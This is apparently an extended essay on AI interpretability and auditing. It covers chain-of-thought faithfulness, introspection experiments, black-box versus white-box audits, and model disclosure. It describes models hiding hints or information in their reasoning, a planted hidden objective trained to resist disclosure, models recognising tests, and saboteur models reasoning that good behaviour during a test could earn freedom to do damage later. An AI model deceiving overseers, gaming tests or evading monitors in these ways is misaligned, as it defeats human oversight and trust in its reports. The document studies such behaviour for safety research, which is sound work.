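Further training may expose differences that ordinary use does not. Training changes many weights slightly, so a network in which small changes produce sensible variations should be easier to adapt. Sheppard and colleagues tested a related idea by adding a second network that learned to compress the first one's internal activity, and training the first both to do its task and to keep that activity easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly produced nearly the same picture as one trained ordinarily, but its internal patterns were much more regular.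 A transformer trained this way to do division needed only about a twelfth as many training steps to succeed on new questions.

This is better evidence than the skulls alone, because Sheppard and colleagues changed how the network trained and measured the effect on learning. It also shows that gradient descent can produce regular internal patterns. However, the comparison includes only the transformer's training steps, not the work of training the second network. The extra pressure might also speed up learning for some reason other than tidier representations. A more direct test would train the bred skull network and its copy on the same new face and compare how many steps each needed.

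## What systems say about how they work

Few people have permission to inspect the internals of a company's model, but anyone can ask a chat assistant how it reached an answer, and it will nearly always give a sensible explanation. Many researchers rely on such text. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Whether an explanation can replace inspection depends on its faithfulness, or how closely it matches the process that produced the answer.

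People's explanations of their own choices aren't always faithful either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their choices, so they name a cause that seems plausible.

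### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then followed the influence of one feature on another. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

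1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path fixes the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. The model combines the two. The numbers ending in 5 around there are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92.

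When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's description is roughly right about the last digit, since the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. But the trace shows the model making a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1.

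Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted the weights towards whatever produced the right digits, which turned out to be two parallel paths. Training also taught the model to predict how people explain a sum, and people who learned arithmetic at school write about carrying the one. Nothing rewarded the model for making its explanation match the paths. The training text could hardly have included a description of those paths, because nobody had traced them yet.

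The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because a feature in the copy might not do the same job in the real model, they tested the last-digit feature by changing the real model's activity. The feature was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995 (1959 plus 36). When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

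### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. Researchers can test a chain of thought without examining the model's internals by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, the answer to every worked example in the prompt was option (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but their explanations gave other reasons.

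Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

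Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions. The models switched to a hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, as two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The type of hint mattered a lot:

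| Hint | Share of switches in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The rates also depend on the hints used and how the text is judged, so a figure such as "25% faithful" doesn't describe the model alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly double its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that blunter hints, a different standard for judging the text and possibly an updated model explain the difference. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

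People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network, so an omission alone doesn't show that the rest is false. This objection is fair for minor influences, but it is less persuasive when the hint changed the answer, because that is the influence a reader would most want to know about. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations each time it receives the same prompt. Some of the changed answers in a hint experiment may therefore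 have causes other than the hint, although Young used settings that reduce this variation.

Hint experiments also test for only one kind of failure, in which the model makes up an explanation to justify an answer it has already settled on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two others. A model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can test for this by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes as it should. A model may also hide information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

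An explanation can leave out a lot and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, eliminating between 11% and 36.5% of the wrong predictions. If a predictor was right 70% of the time without explanations, the best result would raise that to about 81%, leaving nearly two thirds of the errors.

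### Tasks that are too hard without writing

The best argument for trusting a chain of thought applies only to difficult tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, makes this argument for standard transformers. The layers in these models don't loop, so if a task needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model has to write some intermediate results in its text. Models learn from human writing, so by default they write these results in language people can follow.

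The need to write follows from the network's design, but the readable language has only been observed in current models, and training could change it. Even readable text may leave out something that matters. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part without writing. They also distinguish a model's need to write from its propensity to write when it doesn't have to. The experiments with professors and answer keys tested propensity, because a hint that simply gives the answer takes no working out.

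To test whether a model needs its chain of thought to use a hint, researchers need hints that are hard to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve. The answers were whole numbers, so that guessing wouldn't work. The researchers added clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. The researchers measured how well the model could work out each clue without a chain of thought.

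METR collected 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without writing out the steps. In only three of them did the model plausibly neither mention the clue nor show how it had worked it out. This standard is generous, as one of METR's invented examples shows. A model falsely writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then does the sum that the clue requires, and the run would pass because a reader can see the calculation. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even when the clues were hard. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues regularly, and that prompt may have made them write about the clues more than they otherwise would.

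For safety, detecting that a model used a clue may matter more than getting the model to report it. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problems and the chains of thought, but not the clues, and asked it to identify the runs that had used one. o3 identified 99.3% of those runs and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Even with rates this good, if only one run in a thousand involved a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for every real case. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check an alarm.

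*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) compares easy and hard hints on 11 models from six families. It extends work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who tested only Google's Gemini models. In one hard hint, the answer is the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, where X is 23, D is 3, and A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hinted answer is C.

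With easy hints, every model chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With hard hints, the largest difference was 5 points. This supports the argument from necessity, though Dhoot and Hao point out that some models may have ignored the hard hints because they couldn't decode them.

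Whether a task requires writing depends on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could use hints based on multiplying large numbers without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. One such hint was the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Success here doesn't prove that a model can multiply three-digit numbers in one step, because only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder.

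Even when the models could have used a hint silently, they usually mentioned it. They left it out in no more than 30% of cases for any combination of model and task. This is encouraging, but it reflects a tendency that training could remove.

Recent models have weakened both reasons for trusting the text. GPT-6 Astra writes shorter chains of thought and can solve harder problems without any, so fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Astra is much better than its predecessors at changing how it writes its reasoning when told to. Anthropic measured a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1, while Google found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the chains. Researchers can no longer assume that a model is unable to disguise its reasoning, although a model with this ability may not use it.

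Developers disagree more about how to keep reasoning readable than about whether readable reasoning is valuable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI designed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to hide the raw chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train it to look acceptable. Such training might teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training a model to write more informative chains of thought improved monitoring in several settings. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement would last through further training, or whether a model trying to evade the improved monitoring could succeed.

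### Asking a model about an inserted concept

With white-box access, researchers can change a model's internal activity directly instead of through the prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity on a comparison text. This left a pattern that represents capitals. Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activity in some trials and added nothing in control trials.

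In one trial with the capitals pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported what seemed to be an inserted thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the insertion before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the concept. With the pattern inserted at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Anthropic's public models almost never reported an inserted thought in the control trials.

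Lindsey sets several conditions for counting a report as introspection. It must be accurate, unlike Claude's account of carrying the one. It must also depend on the internal state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer fails this condition if it only learned the phrase in training. The state must affect the report without going through text the model has already written, and the model must detect the state, not just be affected by it. If researchers ask a model what it is thinking about and insert "love", it may say "love" just because the insertion made that word more likely. Lindsey therefore asked whether there was an unexpected thought. The right answer is "yes", and inserting the pattern for capital letters doesn't obviously make that word more likely.

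Inserting a thought might still make a model say "yes" to anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested this with Qwen and Llama, two families of models with published weights. In the layers compared, the models agreed with false statements less often than they reported an inserted thought. Control trials produced no false reports in 30 attempts with Qwen and 50 with Llama. With so few trials, the true rates of false reports could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

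A different prompt can make false reports far more common. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B many versions of the question. In one version, the model distinguished insertions from controls with 75.2% accuracy. Adding a document favourable to the idea of introspection lowered accuracy to 37.9%, because the model reported an insertion in 97% of the control trials. A detection rate therefore can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate for the same prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a result as introspection only when the detection rate is higher than the false-positive rate.

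Researchers disagree about how much the successful reports mean. In the experiments with Qwen and Llama, the models often detected an insertion but named the wrong concept, frequently apples. This suggests that they can detect that something is unusual but have little access to what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 concepts and found that detection varied widely between them. The inserted patterns alone explained 44% of this variation, so a fairly simple reaction to certain patterns may account for some of the detections. Lindsey accepts that the mechanism could be shallow and specialised.

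The user who asked about 36 + 59 needs an account of several steps and how they combined, during ordinary use with no inserted concepts. Even a reliable ability to notice inserted concepts would fall short of that. Lindsey could confirm only that Claude had noticed an insertion and named the concept. Claude may have invented the other details in its reports, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

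A report can also depend on a model's internal state and still be false. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But when they also inserted the pattern for bread into Claude's activity before that word, Claude accepted it as intentional.

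## Audits with less and more access

Lindsey knew that Claude was wrong about "bread" because the researchers had inserted both the word and the pattern behind it. Outside auditors of a company's model usually have much less information. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that most outside auditors of leading models could only send prompts and read the replies. They argued that such audits can find problems but give a poor general understanding of a system.

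### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues describe two levels between black-box and white-box access. With grey-box access, an auditor sees some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token. With "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any analysis through the developer's software but can't copy the weights.

| Access | What an auditor can do |
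|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test questions, write attacks by hand, and try attacks that worked on other models |
| Grey-box | Also use token probabilities to guide the search for failures |
| De facto white-box | Also use the weights to search for failures, study and alter internal activity, and train the model further |
| White-box | Also copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Examine the training data, code and methods, and design tests to fill gaps in the developer's own |

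Outside-the-box information is separate from the other levels, so an auditor with every weight may still lack it.

### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues point out that an AI system has far too many possible inputs for auditors to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss rare failures, such as those set off by planted triggers. Without further assumptions, auditors can't be certain from any finite set of queries how the system will behave on other inputs, as Moore proved for much simpler machines.

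Queries also test all of a system's parts at once. If a chat assistant refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. This matters if the company later sells the model without the filter.

The results also depend heavily on the auditor's choice of questions. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, since its explanation may not reflect how it produced its answers. When an auditor does find a failure, the developer can train on the failing examples, but that may not remove the cause.

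White-box access helps with several of these problems. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search for failures instead of searching blindly. Further training can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Outside-the-box information, such as training data, can reveal the sources of problems. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

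Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the value of white-box access, which lets an auditor examine a model's internals. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when users mention that they are conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only compare examples. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information.

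If a classifier found no sign that a model registers a user's politics, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't pander to them, though a better classifier might find one. A successful classifier wouldn't settle the auditor's question, because a model can register a user's politics without pandering to them.

The evidence that white-box attacks are stronger comes largely from systems that process images. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are harder to build for language models, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. They also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Their argument about guarantees is therefore better supported than any claim that white-box auditors will find more faults in practice.

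### The case for queries

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur instead ask how little access an auditor needs. They point out that queries are cheap, don't expose trade secrets, and let an auditor repeat the same test after the developer changes the algorithm or the training data. An auditor can also give one test to several companies' models and compare the results, even if the models have little in common inside.

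Queries can also test the whole product that people use, including its filters and scaffold. An auditor who studies only the weights might find a dangerous ability that no customer can use, or miss a fault in the software around the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited.

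Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting hypothesis is the legal presumption. The choice of presumption can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a rule allows a model to fail on at most one request in 1,000, and an auditor sees no failures in 300 randomly chosen requests. If the law presumes that the model complies, it passes. If the developer has to prove compliance with 95% confidence, 300 requests are too few, because they only show that the failure rate is below about 1%. The auditor would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

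The two positions are compatible. Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors sometimes need more access. Companies also have an interest in how much access auditors get. Casper and colleagues recall that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input-output audits. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

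### One hidden objective and four teams

Researchers can test these arguments by planting a trait in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human ratings. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe three stages of training:

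1. The model read invented documents about some fifty supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for chocolate in recipes.
2. It learned to act on most of these biases. The researchers kept a few out of this stage, to check whether the model would also exploit biases it had only read about.
3. It learned to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective.

Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Between them, the successful teams studied the model's internal features, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data.

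This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it can't isolate the value of inspecting the model's internals. Every team with the weights also had the training data, which included documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. The interpretability tool also benefited from these documents, because Marks and colleagues had trained it on them. Only one team lacked this access, and it might have failed for other reasons, such as less experience or bad luck.

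To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, researchers would need four groups of teams: one with only the weights, one with only the training data, one with both, and one with neither. They would also need several teams in each group and several models.

Marks and colleagues later found that black-box methods could reveal information about the biases by getting the model to write as someone other than the assistant. One such method did so in 11.4% of samples. It almost never worked on the replication, which used a different model and different training. The replication's creators did find an internal feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, but the feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. They already knew what they were looking for, and couldn't say whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

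Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software agents can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, partly because individual agents tended to fixate on their first ideas.

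### AuditBench and later comparisons

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 traits, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They taught each trait through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to discourage confession. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

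An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Some tools included a second model that wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
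| Reports from Petri, an automatic auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a second model writing prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a second model writing prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second model writing prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Adding an "honesty" pattern to the model's internal activity | White-box | 22.3% |

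The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly reduced it on the models trained more strongly not to confess.

Part of the problem was how the agent used the information. One planted model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that would pass only the tests. An interpretability tool found internal features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty pattern misled the agent because models with that pattern often reported faults they didn't have. The agent also underused black-box tools. In two thirds of the runs in which it could have the model continue plain text but had no second model to help, it never tried. AuditBench therefore measures what one agent can learn with each tool, and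 an expert may be able to learn much more.

A better white-box tool has already changed the ranking on some of the models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improved the honesty pattern and the way of applying it, which raised success on models trained with documents from less than 40% with the original honesty tool to between 83% and 91%. The best black-box tool in AuditBench had scored 82.6% and 86.6% on the two groups of such models. AuditBench's ranking is therefore not a general fact about white-box tools.

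Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods did best. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction, and the user's gender. When the models were asked direct questions, an auditor using methods such as starting the model's reply identified the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. Most white-box methods also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its internal activity may contain no trace of the secret for the auditor to find.

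An earlier draft of that work made white-box methods look better. The researchers had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces in the models' internal activity. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation, white-box methods lost their advantage on the models with a secret word.

The success of black-box tools seems to depend on how much a model's text reveals about it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose chains of thought openly used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026) controlled whether models explained themselves faithfully, falsely or not at all. Prompting did at least as well as every white-box method when the explanations were faithful. When they were false or missing,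 a method that traces how changes inside the model would affect its output had an advantage.

A planted trait may also be a poor substitute for one that arises on its own. Researchers usually add it in a short, narrow round of training, which can make it unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with the training method and may not carry over to traits that nobody planted.

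### When queries are enough

Queries work very well on some simpler systems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They left eight models unchanged and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. One kind of flaw cut the predicted odds of a bad outcome by almost two thirds for a particular group of patients.

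GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, using only a tool that returned the model's predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same flaw, the smallest of its kind. Seeing the weights helped very little. When Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of two neural networks, its formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% without the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), their earlier study of simulated networks, similarly found that auditors needed to be able to calculate but that seeing the weights made no difference.

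The auditor had several advantages that someone testing a chat assistant would lack. It received exact numbers, it knew what all 25 inputs meant, and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. The flawed groups contained between 6% and 13% of patients, so a hundred patients chosen at random would probably include several from these groups. By contrast, a secret trigger in a language model might affect fewer than one conversation in a million.

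Astra also reported many things that weren't serious problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described real but small features of the models, while 15% of all checkable reports described something Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. A clinician would have had to sort through these reports, although a program with the same black-box access could do most of the checking.

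Language models with more narrowly hidden traits are much harder to audit. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box techniques detected nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured, whereas checking the training data flagged planted examples. This is evidence that outside-the-box information, such as training data, helps auditors. It is little evidence about whether access to the weights helps, because Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods.

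### Systems that recognise a test

Cen and Alur write that people can behave differently during an audit, but that an AI system's answers in a black-box audit match its behaviour in practice. This is true if the system gets the same inputs in both settings, but an auditor's prompts often differ from real requests, and a model may detect the difference. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reported an example in 2025 in *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*.

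A model may recognise a test without behaving better in it, but if it does behave better, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about real use. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of the auditor's tests, so there is a more than one in three chance that 200 tests will reveal no misbehaviour. In 200 real situations, it would misbehave about 20 times.

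More tests of the same kind would help only if the model sometimes failed to recognise them as tests. If it recognised all of them, a million clean results would be no more informative than ten. An auditor can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real requests, or use white-box access to look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. A bad result is informative even if the model recognised the test, because the model still misbehaved.

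In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behavioural audit could catch models that don't hide their sabotage. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human researcher used its reports and transcripts to correctly classify all five within two hours.

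The automated auditor's overall reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. In one conversation, a saboteur considered whether the situation was a test and reasoned that behaving well might earn it more freedom to do damage later. The auditor could read this reasoning because the model wrote it down. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their aims, and note that models able to recognise audits might evade this method.

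### What inspection can miss

Full access does not guarantee understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this with a machine whose design people already knew. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor, which is far more than anyone can record from a brain.

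In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a chip in turn and checked which games still started. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. Each transistor does a small job that many programs can use, and that game happened to depend on the job when the others did not. A researcher who concluded that one of these was a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because no part of the chip is devoted to Donkey Kong.

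Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns in the transistors' activity and for connections between regions of the chip. Their methods found real patterns but didn't recover the description an engineer would give, in which some parts store numbers, others do arithmetic, and others decode instructions. More suitable experiments might have done better. Researchers who study neural networks can disable parts, but they can also replace internal values with ones they choose and repeat an experiment exactly. Still, having complete data did not settle which experiments Jonas and Kording should run, or at what level they should describe the results.

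Even good experiments may support more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions and listed all the possible explanations. Several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, a single part could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match the same internal activity. All of these explanations met the usual standards for such research.

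Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One part checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. If either part is enough to produce the network's output, an investigator looking for the smallest part that can do the task might find either one. Two investigators could then report different algorithms, each supported by experiments. Someone would have to study both parts to see that the network uses two methods.

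Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, points out that an investigator who decides in advance to measure attention heads, individual features or other parts is assuming that the network organises its computation that way, which it may not. Common methods also measure different things. One replaces a component's activity and records the change in output, while another calculates the effect of a tiny change and assumes that larger changes have proportional effects. Changing two attention heads together measures only their combined effect.

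Erramilli recommends testing an explanation on interventions that the investigator didn't use to develop it. In one experiment, estimates based on tiny changes explained about 82% of the variation in the effects of larger ones, and 96% after a single correction to the estimates' overall size. Such tests can expose a bad explanation, but He and colleagues calculated that certifying a good one may take a great many interventions. If two explanations pass every such test, an auditor can use either to predict the model's behaviour under those conditions, but predicting its behaviour after further training may still require knowing which is right.

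## What would have to be disclosed, and to whom

Auditors can test an explanation on new interventions only if the developer lets them. Most people can't run these tests and have to judge a developer's claims from what it publishes, which varies widely between companies.

### What developers publish now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures about the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its use and effects. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted their own reports, and the index team compiled reports for the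 other six.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may be because the team rewrote many of the index's items in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still finished near the top. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

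Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Stanford HAI notes that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce them. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. They scored about five times as many points as the rest on the resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

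Most companies publish many test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers had no good way to estimate how many answers a model had reproduced from its training data.

The total score is a poor guide to whether a particular claim has support. OpenAI disclosed enough on only two items where Anthropic did not: its rewards for people who report faults and its policy on deleting data. Neither would help someone judge a benchmark result. The scores are also a year old and cover models such as o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

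*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, products in which a model carries out tasks with tools. It records information on six categories, which are legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. A report on the model alone would leave out the scaffold, and therefore much of what a buyer needs to know. The index's creators started it because even basic questions had no clear answers, such as who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people use them. Nobody can judge whether an agent's tests resemble its work without knowing where people use it.

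### Which evidence each claim needs

Disclosure requirements are more useful when they start from the claim being made, because a developer can publish two hundred pages about a model and still leave out the one number that the claim depends on.

| Claim | What the developer would have to disclose | Who could assess it |
|---|---|---|
| A result is correct | The output and a way to check it, such as a formal proof, the data or a program to run | Anyone with the skill, or a trusted agency if publication would be dangerous |
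| A system has a capability | The task set and who chose it, the number of attempts, the failures, the computing used, the scaffold, what people did, and a search for the tasks in the training data | The public for the totals, and outside evaluators for secret questions and training data |
| A system works in a certain way | The architecture, comparisons with parts removed, and access for interventions | Evaluators who can run and alter the model |

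The mathematicians' advisory group asked for many of the items in the second row when it recommended how companies should release AI proofs.

Suppose the invented company behind Meridian now announces, "In one weekend, working alone, Meridian found and repaired 41 faults in popular open-source software. Its new planning module lets it understand a whole program at once."

The first claim is that the 41 faults and repairs are real. For each fault, the company would need to provide the version of the program, an input that makes it fail, and the repair, but nothing about Meridian's design. Anyone could then run the input before and after the repair, and run the program's own tests to see whether the repair had broken something else. If a fault would help attackers, the company could give these details to the program's maintainers and publish them after users had updated.

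The word "alone" and the suggestion that Meridian could do this again are claims about capability. Imagine that the company, when asked, gives these further facts:

- Meridian worked on 500 programs, with four runs on each, at $30 a run.
- It reported 820 faults. Three engineers spent the next week sorting through them and confirmed 41.
- Twelve of the 41 appeared in public bug reports before Meridian's training ended.

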